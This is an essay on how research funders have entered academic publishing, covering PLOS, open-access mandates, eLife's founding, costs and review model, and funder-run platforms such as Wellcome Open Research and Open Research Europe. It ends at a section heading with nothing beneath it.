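# Research funders as publishers: eLife, Plan S and the case for alignment venues

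## How journals confer prestige, and why funders stepped in

An academic journal is a periodical that publishes reports of research, usually after experts in the field have read and criticised them. The form dates from 1665, when Henry Oldenburg started *Philosophical Transactions* in London so that scholars could write to one address instead of to each other. Learned societies published many of the early journals and did not expect a profit. After the Second World War, governments expanded the universities, and commercial firms such as Elsevier and Pergamon Press built large businesses selling journals to university libraries. *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* (Trueblood, Allison and colleagues, 2025) reports about 10,000 journals in 1950 and 80,000 in 2019. It also cites an estimate that by 2015 four companies published half of all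 articles in the natural sciences.

Research funders (government agencies, charities and foundations) mostly left journal publishing alone until about 2000. Several then set out to change it. Three of them founded a journal, eLife, in 2011, and from 2018 a larger group attached strict open-access rules to its grants under Plan S. People who fund research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend) now face a similar choice. The philanthropically funded Alignment Journal opened in October 2026.

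### One paper's route into print

Suppose a cell biologist has finished a study. She may first post the manuscript on a public server as a preprint, which anyone can read but no journal has reviewed. Most journals refuse papers that another journal is considering, so she has to pick one, and she will probably choose one of the most prestigious in her field.

An editor reads the paper first and may reject it without consulting anyone, which is called a desk rejection. Otherwise, the editor invites two or three researchers who work on similar questions to review it. These reviewers write reports, usually anonymously. The editor then rejects the paper or asks for a revision, which can require months of new experiments and another round of reports. After acceptance, copy-editors and typesetters turn the accepted manuscript into the version of record, the final form that other people cite. Funders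 often ask for a free copy of the accepted manuscript and leave the version of record with the publisher. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American government funder of medical research, distinguishes the "Author Accepted Manuscript" from the journal's authoritative copy in *The National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* (2024).

If the editor rejects the paper, the biologist tries another journal, where a new editor and new reviewers usually assess it from the beginning. Trueblood and colleagues describe authors who submit to the next prestigious journal after every rejection. Others never write up a result, because they expect editors to find it too ambiguous or not novel enough.

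Hardly any of the scientific labour in this sequence is paid. Authors give their papers away, reviewers work for free, and many academic editors are paid little or nothing, although the largest journals employ salaried professional editors. Copy-editors, typesetters and the publisher's own staff are paid. Trueblood and colleagues trace the arrangement to the old societies, whose members volunteered to read each other's papers. Commercial publishers copied the practice and saw no need to start paying. The arrangement has been profitable for them. Elsevier's parent company made a 30 per cent profit on science publishing in 2001, as Harmon (2002) reported in *Scientists Secure Funds for New Online Journals*.

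### Four functions in one bundle

*Decoupling the scholarly journal* (Priem and Hemminger, 2012) lists the traditional functions of a journal: archiving, registration (a time stamp that establishes who was first), dissemination and certification. A slightly different division is more useful for the argument about funders.

Distribution gets the paper to readers and keeps it findable. Checking establishes whether the methods and reasoning are sound. Selection picks out the papers that deserve a busy reader's attention. The career signal is what a hiring committee or grant panel infers about the author from the journal's name. Priem and Hemminger leave reward off their list because, they argue, it comes from peers, universities and granting agencies. They are right about its source, but universities and agencies rely on journal names when they decide whom to reward, which is a large part of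 why the system is so hard to change.

Distribution has become cheap. Priem and Hemminger cite a figure of about $7 a paper for arXiv, the preprint server that physicists and computer scientists use, against a fee of $1,350 at the journal PLOS One. The gap overstates the saving, because the arXiv figure is a cost rather than a price and PLOS One also organises peer review. Checking can also be separated from selection. Reviewers for PLOS One judge only whether a study is sound, not how important it might be. The journal published more than 5,000 articles in 2010, so many authors will pay for checking alone.

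*The prestige problem in academia* (2021) argues that researchers save their strongest papers for journals that filter for importance, because a journal that doesn't filter cannot build up a high impact factor. The impact factor is a journal's average number of citations per recent article, published every year by the data company Clarivate. If a journal published 400 articles in 2023 and 2024 combined, and those articles drew 4,000 citations in 2025, its impact factor for 2025 is 10. A few highly cited papers can raise the average, so it is a poor guide to any single article, but committees still use it as a proxy for prestige.

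Priem and Hemminger blame the slow pace of reform on journals' bundling of functions. An author who wants a different kind of review cannot get it from her usual journal, and a reformer who wants to offer it has to build a new journal, which is expensive and risky. Priem and Hemminger propose letting separate services compete for each function. They list six early "overlay" journals, which reviewed papers and then linked to copies on a preprint server. The results were discouraging, since five of the six had gone back to conventional publishing, and nobody had asked the editors why.

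### Who pays

Under the subscription model, libraries pay and authors usually do not, but readers without library access meet a paywall. Open access articles are free for anyone to read online, usually under a licence that also permits reuse. Often the author, her university or her funder pays the publisher an article processing charge (APC). In diamond open access, neither readers nor authors pay, because institutions or funders cover the costs directly.

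APCs move the barrier from readers to authors. Herzog (2026), a former journal editor, writes in *Academic publishing as a public good* that the charges are usually four-digit dollar sums, which shuts out scholars at poorer universities. She adds that publishers paid per article have a reason to accept more of them. Many universities now sign transformative agreements, contracts that redirect their former subscription spending to open-access publishing. Authors at these universities pay nothing until the year's quota runs out, which in Herzog's experience happens around October.

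Diamond journals avoid both barriers, but Herzog points out that their editors often do everything themselves, from submission to publication, and that a new title needs years to earn a reputation. She prefers a variant called subscribe to open, in which a group of libraries pays a professional publisher to make a journal free for everyone. This depends on librarians paying even though they could read the journal for free. Herzog thinks enough of them will, because they are angry at the present system.

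### Why no author can leave alone

Researchers keep publishing in prestigious journals, despite the many complaints and the low cost of distribution, because of what Herzog calls a collective action problem. A hiring committee with two hundred applications cannot read everyone's papers, so it looks at where they appeared. An author who moves to an unknown journal loses that signal and changes nothing, since her rivals are still publishing in the famous ones. Every author may prefer that they all move, but each still does better by staying. Herzog has watched colleagues at university meetings "fight tooth and nail" against proposals to stop paying the top journals' fees.

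The difficulty might be temporary, because if enough good authors moved, committees would learn to respect the new venue and moving would stop being a sacrifice. Marc Kirschner, then chairman of cell biology at Harvard Medical School, described it to Harmon as a hump, beyond which people would no longer ask "Why should I risk it?" On this view, a single large push could be enough. A less hopeful view is that places at the top are scarce by definition, so authors who left the old hierarchy together would soon build another. Both views can be true, in which case reform could change who owns the prestigious journals and what they charge without making careers depend on them any less.

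In 1999 Patrick Brown, a Stanford geneticist annoyed at how hard it was to get hold of papers, talked to Harold Varmus, then director of the NIH. Varmus agreed to fund PubMed Central, a free public archive of biomedical papers, which opened in 2000. Few journals joined, so Brown, Varmus and the biologist Michael Eisen circulated an open letter under the name Public Library of Science (PLOS). The signers pledged that from September 2001 they would publish in, edit or review for, and subscribe to only journals that released their papers to free archives within six months of publication.

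More than 26,000 scientists had signed the boycott pledge by 31 August 2001, the day before the deadline. In a letter to them that day, Public Library of Science (2001) conceded that too few journals had complied to publish all the signers' work, and suggested the next best option for papers that no compliant journal suited. Some respected journals had agreed, including the *British Medical Journal* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, but most had not. Keeping the pledge, unlike signing it, could lose a researcher a job. Dawn's *Online service challenges science journals* reported that the boycott had little effect on publishers and that researchers under pressure to publish, especially young ones, found it hard to carry out.

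### What a funder can do about it

Unlike an author, a funder does not need a job or a promotion. It supports many scientists at once, so a single decision can affect thousands of papers, and the habits of its own grant panels help give journal names their value. It also already pays for much of the system. Brown, Eisen and Varmus (2003), in *Why PLoS Became a Publisher*, argued that a large part of the $9 billion a year that science journals earned came directly or indirectly from grants and research budgets. They wrote that, by most estimates, the essential costs of publishing were less than 1 per cent of spending on sponsored research.

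Funders have three levers:

- They can build a venue, such as a new journal. That gives authors somewhere to go, though it opens with no reputation.
- They can buy services, by paying APCs or by supporting archives and preprint servers. This takes away the expense and leaves the career risk where it was.
- They can set grant conditions. A condition binds all of a funder's grantees together, so none of them falls behind the others by complying, although they may fall behind researchers with a different funder.

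None of the three controls a university's appointments committee. *What Zohran Mamdani can teach us about changing the publishing system*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, therefore argues that presidents, provosts and deans hold the decisive power, because they control the criteria for hiring and promotion.

Three funders matter most in what follows. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) described itself in 2007 as the largest private funder of biomedical research in the United States, spending more than $500 million a year on research. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity founded in 1936 under the will of the drug manufacturer Sir Henry Wellcome, was spending over £400 million a year by 2005. Germany's Max Planck Society, which is funded mainly by public money, runs its own research institutes and so employs many of the scientists it funds.

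### PLOS and the first open-access rules

After the boycott failed, the PLOS founders decided to publish journals themselves. According to Harmon, several traditional science foundations turned them down before the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, endowed by a co-founder of Intel, gave them $9 million in December 2002. Authors would pay about $1,500 an article, and HHMI promised to cover that charge for its 350 investigators (by Mantell's count).

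*PLOS Biology* appeared in October 2003. Its founders wanted it to compete with the most prestigious journals, so they gave it strict review and a distinguished editorial board. Brown and colleagues compared the older journals' brand names to a designer logo that raises the status of whatever carries it, and they thanked their first authors for their courage. Even the Moore Foundation's senior director for science, Edward Penhoet, expected scientists to keep publishing in *Cell* for now. Other funders were becoming more willing to pay for publication. Open-access advocate Peter Suber attended a meeting at HHMI's headquarters in April 2003 and reported, in a note on the *Bethesda statement on open access publishing* (2003), that the agencies there agreed they could and should cover APCs.

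Funders next turned to grant conditions, and the NIH's policy allows a before-and-after comparison. In May 2005 the NIH asked grantees to deposit their accepted manuscripts in PubMed Central. By the end of that year the archive had received 1,636 of 43,000 eligible papers, just under 4 per cent, according to the weblog Open Access News (2006). Over the whole voluntary period, which ended in December 2007, the NIH collected 19 per cent from all sources. Congress then ordered it to require deposit, with a delay of up to twelve months before public release, and the rule took effect in April 2008. In the first five months the rate rose to an estimated 56 per cent, as NIH (2009) reported in the *Federal Register*. The agency was also improving its submission system and signing up publishers to deposit on authors' behalf, so the requirement may not account for the whole increase, but a jump that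 large is hard to explain without it. The archive has since made more than 1.5 million articles on NIH-supported research free, and in July 2025 the agency abolished the permitted delay, as Bhattacharya (2025) announced in *Accelerating Access to Research Results*.

Wellcome made deposit mandatory without first trying a voluntary policy. From October 2005 it required deposit within six months as a condition of every new grant, and a year later it extended the rule to existing grants. Kiley (2005), writing from the Trust, claimed that no scientific funder had required this before. The rule alone did not secure full compliance, and in 2012 Wellcome announced that it might withhold the final payment on a grant and disregard non-compliant papers when their authors applied for more money (Price, 2012).

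The deposit rules were much less demanding than the boycott had been. Scientists could still publish in *Nature*, provided the journal allowed the deposit. Readers gained a free copy, but the same journals still selected the papers and conferred the prestige that helped scientists' careers. HHMI came closer to interfering with the choice of journal. From January 2008 it required its scientists to publish their original research only in journals that permitted free access within six months, and it offered up to $2,000 an article towards the charges. Its president, Thomas Cech, presented the policy as a balance between public access and scholarly freedom.

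## 2011 to 2017: three funders found eLife

### What the founders disliked about the leading journals

In December 2010 HHMI and the Wellcome Trust went beyond deposit rules and, with the Max Planck Society, invited prominent biologists to an HHMI research campus to discuss starting a journal. Randy Schekman, a Berkeley cell biologist who became the journal's first editor-in-chief, recalled in *Progress and promise* (2019) that many of them were impatient with the delays they had met at *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*.

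The scientists complained that reviewers at these journals kept asking for more experiments, and that salaried professional editors made all the decisions. They thought the journals' business depended on exclusivity and the editors paid too much attention to the impact factor. Young researchers felt they needed a paper in one of the three to get a permanent post. Some people asked why biology needed another journal. Harold Varmus, by then director of the National Cancer Institute, advised that a new one would have to do something different to stand out.

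Paywalls were only one of several complaints. In *Bringing eLife to life*, Mark Patterson (2013), who ran eLife's staff, added that papers went through repeated rounds of revision and that useful data ended up in supplementary files that few people could use. He explained that the founders saw these faults everywhere but thought they were worst at the top journals. They expected to influence other journals most by offering an alternative there. A journal that checked only for soundness, like PLOS One, would not have competed for the same papers, so eLife had to be selective from the start.

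The three organisations announced the journal in June 2011, before they had named it. In the Max Planck Society's *Leading research organisations announce top-tier, open access journal*, they promised an online, open-access journal edited by active scientists, usually with only one round of revisions. They would pay the launch costs and leave the long-term business model to the editor-in-chief.

### Recruiting editors

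Schekman was near the end of a five-year term as editor of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) when Robert Tjian, president of HHMI and a Berkeley colleague, urged him to take the job. The founders introduced him and his senior colleagues in November 2011 in the Max Planck Society's *Editorial team announced for ‘eLife’, the new open access journal* (2011). The deputy editors were Fiona Watt, a British biologist with Wellcome funding, and Detlef Weigel of the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology.

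eLife borrowed its first reputation from its editors, who were already eminent. Several of them owed part of their standing or income to the founders. Of the 18 editors on the list that HHMI published, six held HHMI titles and two worked at Max Planck institutes.

In December 2011, a writer for The Scholarly Kitchen, the Society for Scholarly Publishing's blog, asked whether a top-tier journal could do without professional editors. The doubt was reasonable, since scientists who run laboratories have little time for other people's manuscripts. In *A year in the life of eLife*, Schekman, Watt and Weigel (2013) conceded that professional editors have fewer distractions, but argued that they often lack the detailed knowledge to judge the manuscripts they handle. eLife's solution was to pay its academic editors and appoint many of them. It had 175 reviewing editors under the senior team when it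 opened for submissions in June 2012.

### From submission to decision letter

The editors agreed on a review process at a meeting in New York in December 2011. A senior editor read each new submission and decided, usually after consulting a colleague in the field, whether to invite a full submission. A reviewing editor handled each full submission, normally writing one of the reviews and recruiting one or two other reviewers.

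Unusually, once all the reports were in, eLife's reviewers learned one another's names, read one another's reports and discussed the paper online, sometimes for several days and in more than 30 comments. If they favoured publication, they agreed on which revisions were essential. The reviewing editor then wrote a single decision letter, preferably with no more than 1,000 words on the essential points. Most journals sent the author two or three separate reports, which might contradict each other.

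*The eLife approach to peer review* (Schekman, Watt and Weigel, 2013) also limited what reviewers could demand. Reviewers could ask for new experiments only if the main conclusions depended on them and the authors could finish them in a reasonable time, which Schekman later gave as two months. If a paper needed more than that, reviewers were supposed to reject it. The rule spared authors open-ended revisions, but it presumably also led to the rejection of some papers that another journal would have accepted after a year of extra work.

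The reviewing editor usually judged revised papers without sending them back to the reviewers. Patterson said this happened with about 70 per cent of revisions. If the authors agreed, eLife then published the decision letter and their reply next to the article.

Schekman took the idea of an online discussion from PNAS, where he had seen editorial staff consult each other this way. He thought anonymity had made reviewers needlessly negative, and that they would behave better if they had to defend their demands to colleagues who knew their identities. One worry was that junior reviewers would not contradict famous ones. The editors reported in 2013 that young reviewers had not been reluctant to do so and that every discussion had ended in consensus. This is weak evidence, because reviewers who kept quiet out of deference would also have produced a consensus.

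### Speed and acceptance

In 2013 the median author waited about three days for the initial decision and 27 days from full submission to the decision after review. Acceptance came less than 80 days after full submission. eLife's annual report for 2015 gave medians of four days and 33 days for the same two decisions, and 116 days from initial submission to acceptance. The acceptance times aren't directly comparable because the 2015 figure is measured from initial rather than full submission, but the two decision times rose only modestly. Meanwhile, the number of papers grew from 27 in the last months of 2012 to 833 in 2015.

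Senior editors rejected most submissions at the quick first decision. In the early period, about 43 per cent got past them, and reviewers turned down about 40 per cent of those, which gives an acceptance rate of roughly 26 per cent (0.43 × 0.60). Matthews (2016), in *How is eLife measuring up?*, likewise reported a rate of more than one in four at the start, and gave a rate of about 15 per cent for 2015. *Science* accepted 6 to 7 per cent.

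### The first papers and PubMed Central

eLife received about 100 submissions in its first two months and accepted several papers in August 2012, but its website was not ready. On 15 October it released four of them on PubMed Central, which the US National Library of Medicine runs. One identified a molecule from bacteria that affects how a single-celled relative of animals develops, which bears on the origin of multicellular life. Another described a hormone that greatly extended the lives of mice. The other two concerned misfolded proteins in yeast and the chemical defences of plants. Schekman, Patterson and colleagues (2012), in *Launching eLife, Part 1*, said they wanted to avoid unnecessary delay. The journal's own site opened on 13 December.

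Other publishers objected that they had to wait months to get into PubMed Central. They also said that inclusion gave a journal credibility, because it put the journal's papers into PubMed, the index that biomedical researchers search. Kent Anderson, who then ran a medical journal, led the criticism. In *Something's Rotten in Bethesda* (2012), published in The Scholarly Kitchen, he accused PubMed Central of competing with publishers and bending its own criteria. He then obtained internal emails under the Freedom of Information Act and reproduced many of them there in 2013.

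In February 2012 Patterson asked PubMed Central's managers whether eLife could use the archive as "the publication vehicle" before the journal launched. He said that authors were reluctant to wait until the autumn, and that a preview of good papers would "build confidence in the journal". David Lipman, who oversaw the archive, was willing, provided that eLife existed as a journal by the time its first article appeared. PubMed Central's published policy required a reasonable number of articles before the library could judge a journal's quality, and eLife had none. The library created a catalogue record for eLife within seven working days, by Anderson's count. A librarian thought this "safe enough" because the founders were top-tier organisations and Lipman had approved.

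Three days after the launch, an employee of the open-access publisher Frontiers asked why PubMed Central had accepted eLife with ten articles when Frontiers journals needed 30. A manager at the archive replied that the minimum could vary with the credentials of the publisher, its sponsors and its editors. Another official had already seen a draft of eLife's launch editorial and joked that the archive would like eLife "to pretend that we're complete strangers in public". The draft thanked the archive's staff and described the release as an unusual step, but the published version omitted both passages.

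According to Anderson, Lipman had told him that eLife went through the normal application process, and Patterson had disputed that PubMed Central was acting as the journal's main publisher. The emails make Lipman's claim hard to accept. They also show that eLife wanted speed and hoped the archive would reassure authors. It is less clear whether the favour was improper. If sponsors' credentials are a fair guide to a journal's future quality, PubMed Central had a reason to make an exception for eLife, but it should have published the rule and applied it to everyone. Nothing in the emails casts doubt on the four papers.

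### Could funders' editors judge funders' grantees?

The founders set eLife up as a separate non-profit company, registered in the United States and Britain, with its own board of directors, chaired in 2015 by Toby Coppel, a partner in a London investment firm. The editors alone decided what to publish, and they considered papers regardless of who had paid for the research. Herbert Jäckle, vice-president of the Max Planck Society, had said at the outset that the editorial team must be independent of the journal's financial backers.

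Anderson thought these arrangements inadequate. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Recuse, Refuse, or Excuse* (2012), he pointed out that eLife paid its editors with the founders' money and that those editors judged papers by the founders' grantees. He cited the guidelines of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which require editors who make final decisions to have no financial involvement in the matters they judge. He argued that funders want the research they have paid for to look important, so someone independent of them should assess it. He also worried that a Wellcome grantee with a strong result might feel obliged to send it to Wellcome's journal, and that one with a weak result might expect an easy acceptance there.

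Several readers replied in the comments that the founders would gain nothing by filling a journal with poor papers, which would damage the journal's reputation and their own. One added that learned societies publish their own members' work and nobody objects. Another noted that the reviewing editors were academics with university salaries, although eLife paid them too.

These replies address the fear that eLife would publish bad work, but not another commenter's subtler concern that editors might prefer a grantee's paper to an equally good one by someone else. eLife had no quota, so accepting a grantee's paper did not force out another, but an editor who hoped for another HHMI grant could still be lenient in a borderline case. One way to check would be to compare acceptance rates for the founders' grantees with those for other authors with similar standing. Anderson argued from the structure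 of the arrangement and gave no example of a biased decision.

### What it cost

The founders provided £18 million for the first five years, according to Times Higher Education's *Open access journal eLife introduces author fee*. In 2013, Schekman, Watt and Weigel had given a lower figure of almost £15 million. In June 2016 the founders promised another £25 million for 2017 to 2022, according to *Open-access journal eLife gets £25-million boost* (Currier, 2016), which quoted the sum from *Nature*. Authors paid nothing until the end of 2016.

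eLife's articles were very expensive to publish at first. Anderson (2014) divided its 2013 spending by its output and got about $14,000 per article. eLife's own figure for that year was higher, at more than £12,000, and it expected to spend £3,147 per article in 2016, according to Times Higher Education's *eLife reveals publication costs to spark debate on journal prices* (2016). The editor-in-chief of *Nature* had estimated £20,000 to £30,000 per article for his own journal, which also prints a magazine and employs journalists.

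Part of the fall came from spreading fixed costs, such as staff and software, over more papers. Selectivity raises the cost per published paper, because a journal that charges only for published papers must also recover the cost of the ones it rejects. A reader who had chaired a European study of publishing costs gave an example in a comment on Anderson's post. If handling the review of one submission costs $250, a journal that accepts half its submissions spends $500 on review for each paper it publishes, and a journal that accepts one in twenty spends $5,000. Another reader objected that the second figure is too high, because selective journals reject many papers quickly and cheaply.

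The accounts for 2015 allow a calculation of the subsidy per paper. HHMI and Wellcome each gave £1.84 million that year and the Max Planck Society £0.47 million, making £4.15 million in all. eLife spent £3.86 million and put the rest into its reserves. With no fees coming in, the founders were paying the whole cost of its 833 papers:

| 2015 | Total | Per paper |
|---|---|---|
| All spending | £3.86 million | about £4,630 |
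| Publishing only (78 per cent of spending) | about £3.01 million | about £3,610 |
| Payments to editors (33 per cent of publishing costs) | about £0.99 million | about £1,190 |

The remaining 22 per cent of spending went on technology, including open-source software for other publishers to use. Having scientists in charge meant paying them as editors, and these payments rose to 38 per cent of publishing costs in 2016, according to the Max Planck Society's *eLife Annual Report 2016*.

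Poynder (2012) quoted the argument that eLife, by charging no fees, might undermine open-access publishers that had to charge them, and so set back the cause it was meant to serve. The subsidy also makes eLife's early popularity harder to interpret, because authors may have been attracted by free publication as well as by the reviewing. Schekman and Patterson (2016), in *Building a sustainable future for eLife*, accepted that free publication had helped to attract good papers.

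From January 2017 eLife charged $2,500 for each accepted paper and waived the fee for authors who could not afford it. Schekman and Patterson set the fee to cover the extra cost of each additional article, while the founders kept paying the fixed costs, so the journal could grow without a larger grant. Schekman and Patterson had considered a submission fee, which would have made rejected authors share the cost of review, but decided this would be unfair because some of those authors received much less feedback than others.

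The fee did not drive many authors away. eLife had expected more than 8,000 submissions in 2016 and received 7,671 in 2018. Many authors could pass the charge on to a funder or university, so these figures are weak evidence of what they would have paid themselves. By 2019 Sweden's Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation had joined the three founders as a backer. The funders later stopped subsidising the journal's basic operation, and eLife raised the fee to $3,000 in April 2021 (eLife, *Changes to our publication fee*).

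### A selective journal against "luxury" journals

In December 2013, the month he received a Nobel Prize, Schekman published *How journals like Nature, Cell and Science are damaging science* in the *Guardian*. He called the three "luxury" journals and accused them of keeping their numbers of papers artificially low, much as fashion houses make limited editions. He announced that his laboratory would stop sending them its work. Schekman also edited a competing journal, and the pledge was far less risky for a Nobel laureate than for the students and postdoctoral researchers in his laboratory, who still had to find jobs.

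He and his deputies had made the argument about scarcity more carefully in their review of eLife's first year. They compared the top print journals to Google, which had so many excellent applicants that it didn't worry about turning most of them away. Those journals still had page budgets left over from print and rejected good papers for lack of space. eLife had no page budget and would publish every paper that met its standard.

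This difference is real but smaller than it sounds, because eLife's standard was high and partly a matter of taste. Senior editors decided whether a paper was a significant achievement before anyone had reviewed it in depth. The acceptance rate fell from about 26 to 15 per cent without any quota. Later submissions may have been weaker, or the editors may have become stricter as more papers arrived. Either way, most authors who submitted to eLife had to start again at another journal, and hiring committees took a paper there as evidence that its author had passed a severe selection.

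The impact factor caused similar trouble. eLife opposed its use from the beginning and helped to draft the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which asks institutions to judge research on its merits instead of by the journal it appears in. But an outside company calculates impact factors, and eLife soon had one. In 2016 Matthews noted that it was lower than *Nature*'s and that some researchers hoping for promotion still watched the number. In 2019 Schekman regretted that so many scientists were "in thrall" to it.

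The founders had moved editorial decisions from professional editors to working scientists and made the journal free to read. Publishing in eLife still carried a career signal, and the journal could hardly have attracted ambitious authors so quickly without it. eLife's next editors went much further. In *Peer review without gatekeeping*, Eisen, Akhmanova and colleagues (2022) announced that the journal would stop accepting or rejecting papers after review.

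## 2016 to 2026: funders pay for platforms and preprint servers

eLife's founders had to recruit editors and set up a company. Wellcome did very little of this itself when it opened a second venue in 2016, while still supporting eLife. Instead, it bought a service from F1000 Research, a London company that had run its own publishing platform since 2013. F1000 offered funders a "white-labelled version" of that platform, meaning the same software and staff under the customer's name. Wellcome called its version Wellcome Open Research.

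### How Wellcome Open Research works

Every submitted paper must have at least one author with a grant from Wellcome or a partner scheme. One partner is the India Alliance, which Wellcome funds jointly with the Indian government and which has its own page on the platform, according to F1000's *Wellcome Open Research*. F1000's staff then run basic checks, such as for plagiarism and missing ethical approval, but do not judge whether the result is important. If the paper passes, F1000 publishes it immediately, labelled as not yet reviewed.

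Peer review then happens in public. The authors suggest reviewers and F1000 invites them. Each reviewer signs a report and marks the article as approved, approved with reservations or not approved, and the report appears beside the article. The authors can answer and post a new version. An article passes once it has two approvals, or one approval and two approvals with reservations. F1000 then sends it to PubMed and other indexes. An article that never passes stays online with its critical reports but doesn't appear in those indexes.

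Wellcome said at the launch that it wanted reviewers to help authors improve their work, rather than privately help an editor decide whether to accept it. Of the journal's four functions, the platform handles distribution and checking but not selection.

The obvious weakness is that authors choose their own reviewers. Signed, public reports partly remedy this, because any reader can see whether a reviewer is a former colleague of the author and whether the report is perfunctory. But a junior scientist may hesitate to criticise a senior one in a signed report.

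### Volume, speed and cost

F1000's *Wellcome Case Study* (2021) lists the ten venues that published the most Wellcome-funded papers in 2020. Wellcome Open Research came first with 292, followed by *Nature Communications* with 286. eLife had 166 and *Nature* 85. Wellcome Open Research published 18 per cent of the ten venues' combined total, but a smaller share of all the papers by Wellcome's researchers that year, many of which went to other journals.

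Wellcome Open Research's first place depends on what counts as a paper. According to STM Publishing, 143 of its 292 articles were not traditional research articles, and authors might have had trouble publishing them elsewhere. The platform takes types such as study protocols and data notes, which describe a dataset without drawing conclusions from it. If the other venues' papers were nearly all conventional articles, the remaining 149 would put Wellcome Open Research fifth, behind eLife. Special article types made up a similar share over a longer period, at 54 per cent of the 1,183 articles published by the end of 2021, according to F1000's *Empowering Wellcome to publish diverse research outputs*.

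F1000 published most articles within 25 days of submission, and the first review arrived about 21 days after publication. Among articles that passed review, the median time from submission to passing was 94 days. eLife's median in 2015 was not much slower, at 116 days from submission to acceptance, but readers of Wellcome Open Research could see the paper for most of the 94 days.

STM Publishing describes the platform's average charge as significantly cheaper than other routes to open access. This is plausible because the fee does not have to cover the review of rejected papers or a large board of paid academic editors like eLife's. The European Commission budgeted about €1,140 an article for a similar service (€6.4 million for about 5,600 articles), including the cost of building and promoting it. By comparison, eLife spent about £3,610 a paper on publishing alone in 2015.

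### Gates and the European Commission buy the same service

The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, an American charity that spends heavily on global health, opened Gates Open Research in 2017. F1000 supplied the platform, so papers went through the same steps as on Wellcome's platform, but the subject matter differed. F1000 described an emphasis on global health and on implementation research, which studies how to get a proven treatment into use, and reported high demand from grantees who wanted to publish policy reports. The foundation has since put more weight on preprints, which its 2025 grant policy requires.

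The Commission's first tender for a platform, in 2018, ended without a contract because it judged every bid "unacceptable and irregular", Research Professional News reported. For the second tender, it halved the minimum annual turnover for bidders to €500,000 so that smaller publishers could compete. F1000 won that contract in 2020. The contract had the Commission pay all article fees directly, according to Research Information's *F1000 research wins EC open access platform bid*. The platform, Open Research Europe (ORE), opened in 2021 to anyone with a grant from the EU's research programmes.

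Few EU grantees used Open Research Europe (ORE). The plan was for 5,600 articles over four years, less than a tenth of what researchers had published under the EU programme by the time of the tender. ORE published a little over 1,500 in its first five years, according to CERN's *A new chapter for Open Research Europe* (2026). Wellcome's platform published 1,183 in roughly the same length of time, with a far smaller pool of grantees. (F1000 put the EU programme's grants at about €80 billion.) Neither funder required its grantees to use its platform. Differences between their researchers may partly explain the gap in uptake. Wellcome's are mostly biomedical scientists, many of whom produce protocols and datasets they need somewhere to publish, whereas ORE also had to attract historians and engineers.

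The low volume also makes ORE's cost per article uncertain. The European Commission's *FWC Open Research Platform 2024-2026* (2022), the tender notice for a second contract, estimated that contract's value at €2 million. If the Commission had spent both budgets in full, the 1,500 articles would have cost about €5,600 each. The actual cost was probably much lower, because the Commission paid by the article and most of the articles it had planned for never came.

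### The sale of F1000 Research

In January 2020 Taylor & Francis, a large commercial publisher owned by the British company Informa, bought F1000 Research from its founder, Vitek Tracz. The Bookseller's *Taylor & Francis buys F1000 Research Ltd* reported that the price was undisclosed and that F1000 Research had 40 staff, would stay in London and would operate independently. In its announcement, Taylor & Francis listed Wellcome and the Gates Foundation among the clients it was acquiring.

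The funders had no say in the sale. The platforms carried their names, but F1000 owned the software and employed the staff, and Tracz could sell the company to whomever he liked. Money that funders spent on an alternative to the big publishers would now go to one of those publishers. *F1000 buyout may have 'strange consequences'* (Bisson and Eve, 2020) reported warnings that the sale could cause problems for funders promoting open access.

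The service seems to have survived the change of owner. After the sale, the Commission gave F1000 the first ORE contract and then a second, so it evidently did not regard commercial ownership as a disqualification. According to Taylor & Francis, F1000 kept providing the technology, editorial work and communications under the second contract. But the funders lost control over who their supplier would be, and this may soon happen again. On 6 October 2026 Informa announced that it would separate Taylor & Francis from the rest of the group. Informa's *Growth, Focus and International Expansion* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for the outcome of a review of "all options". Funders who still use F1000 could then be dealing with its third owner in about seven years.

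A funder that buys a service can in principle leave when the contract ends, but it needs a replacement, and the Commission took four years to arrange one.

### Open Research Europe changes hands

Johnson (2022), a research consultant, studied for the Commission how several funders might run ORE together in *Operationalising Open Research Europe as a collective publishing enterprise*. Johnson thought few if any of Europe's national non-profit publishing schemes could grow as large as ORE. Research Professional News covered the study in *But scaling up Open Research Europe will be challenging, warns consultant*, which stressed the difficulty of expanding ORE to potentially every academic in Europe.

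The new ORE opened on 3 November 2026. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, hosts and operates it. Open Research Europe's *How ORE works* gives a budget of €16.6 million for 2026 to 2030, of which the Commission pays 60 per cent and a group of research funders and institutions pays 40 per cent. The page gives the number of member organisations as 17 but lists 16, plus the Commission as a permanent observer. The Brussels Times' *Open access publishing expands as EU platform scraps fees for 11 countries* also gives 16. Divided among 16 members, the group's share averages roughly €83,000 a year each, which is a small sum for a national research council.

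The funders' group governs Open Research Europe (ORE), and CERN handles its technology and operations. Editorial staff are now in-house, although ORE's *FAQ* says outside suppliers still help with initial checks, typesetting and contact with reviewers. The platform runs on Open Journal Systems, free software that 58,000 journals use, and CERN will give those journals any features it develops for ORE. If CERN withdrew, another host could take over the same software. The funders control the parts that would be hardest to replace and pay outsiders for routine work.

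ORE, a diamond open-access venue, still uses a process it calls publish-review-curate (PRC). Staff check a paper and publish it, named reviewers then assess it in public, and papers that pass go into subject collections. The main change for authors is that a paper now qualifies if one of them works at an institution in any of the 11 countries whose funders have joined, with or without an EU grant. CERN puts the number of eligible scientists at more than 2.5 million.

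Owning the platform has not made it cheap. The new budget averages €3.3 million a year, about twice the annual rate the Commission planned in its successful tender. At the old pace of about 300 articles a year, each would cost about €11,000. To bring that down to €2,000, ORE would have to publish about 1,660 a year, or one for every 1,500 eligible scientists. That doesn't look impossible, but it is more than five times the old pace. Some of the money presumably pays for moving to the new system, which would make the early years look more expensive than the later ones.

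In 2023 the governments of the EU's member states called the costs of publishing unsustainable and asked for non-profit venues that charge nobody. Johnson (2024), in *Not for profit scholarly publishing might not be cheaper and that's ok*, warned against judging such ventures by price, arguing that expecting new non-profit providers to undercut commercial ones would keep them small or make them fail. ORE's budget supports his point that non-profit publishing might not be cheaper. F1000 could spread the cost of one system over its own platform and those of several funders, while a single non-profit venue has to cover the whole cost from its first article.

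### The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and the biology preprint servers

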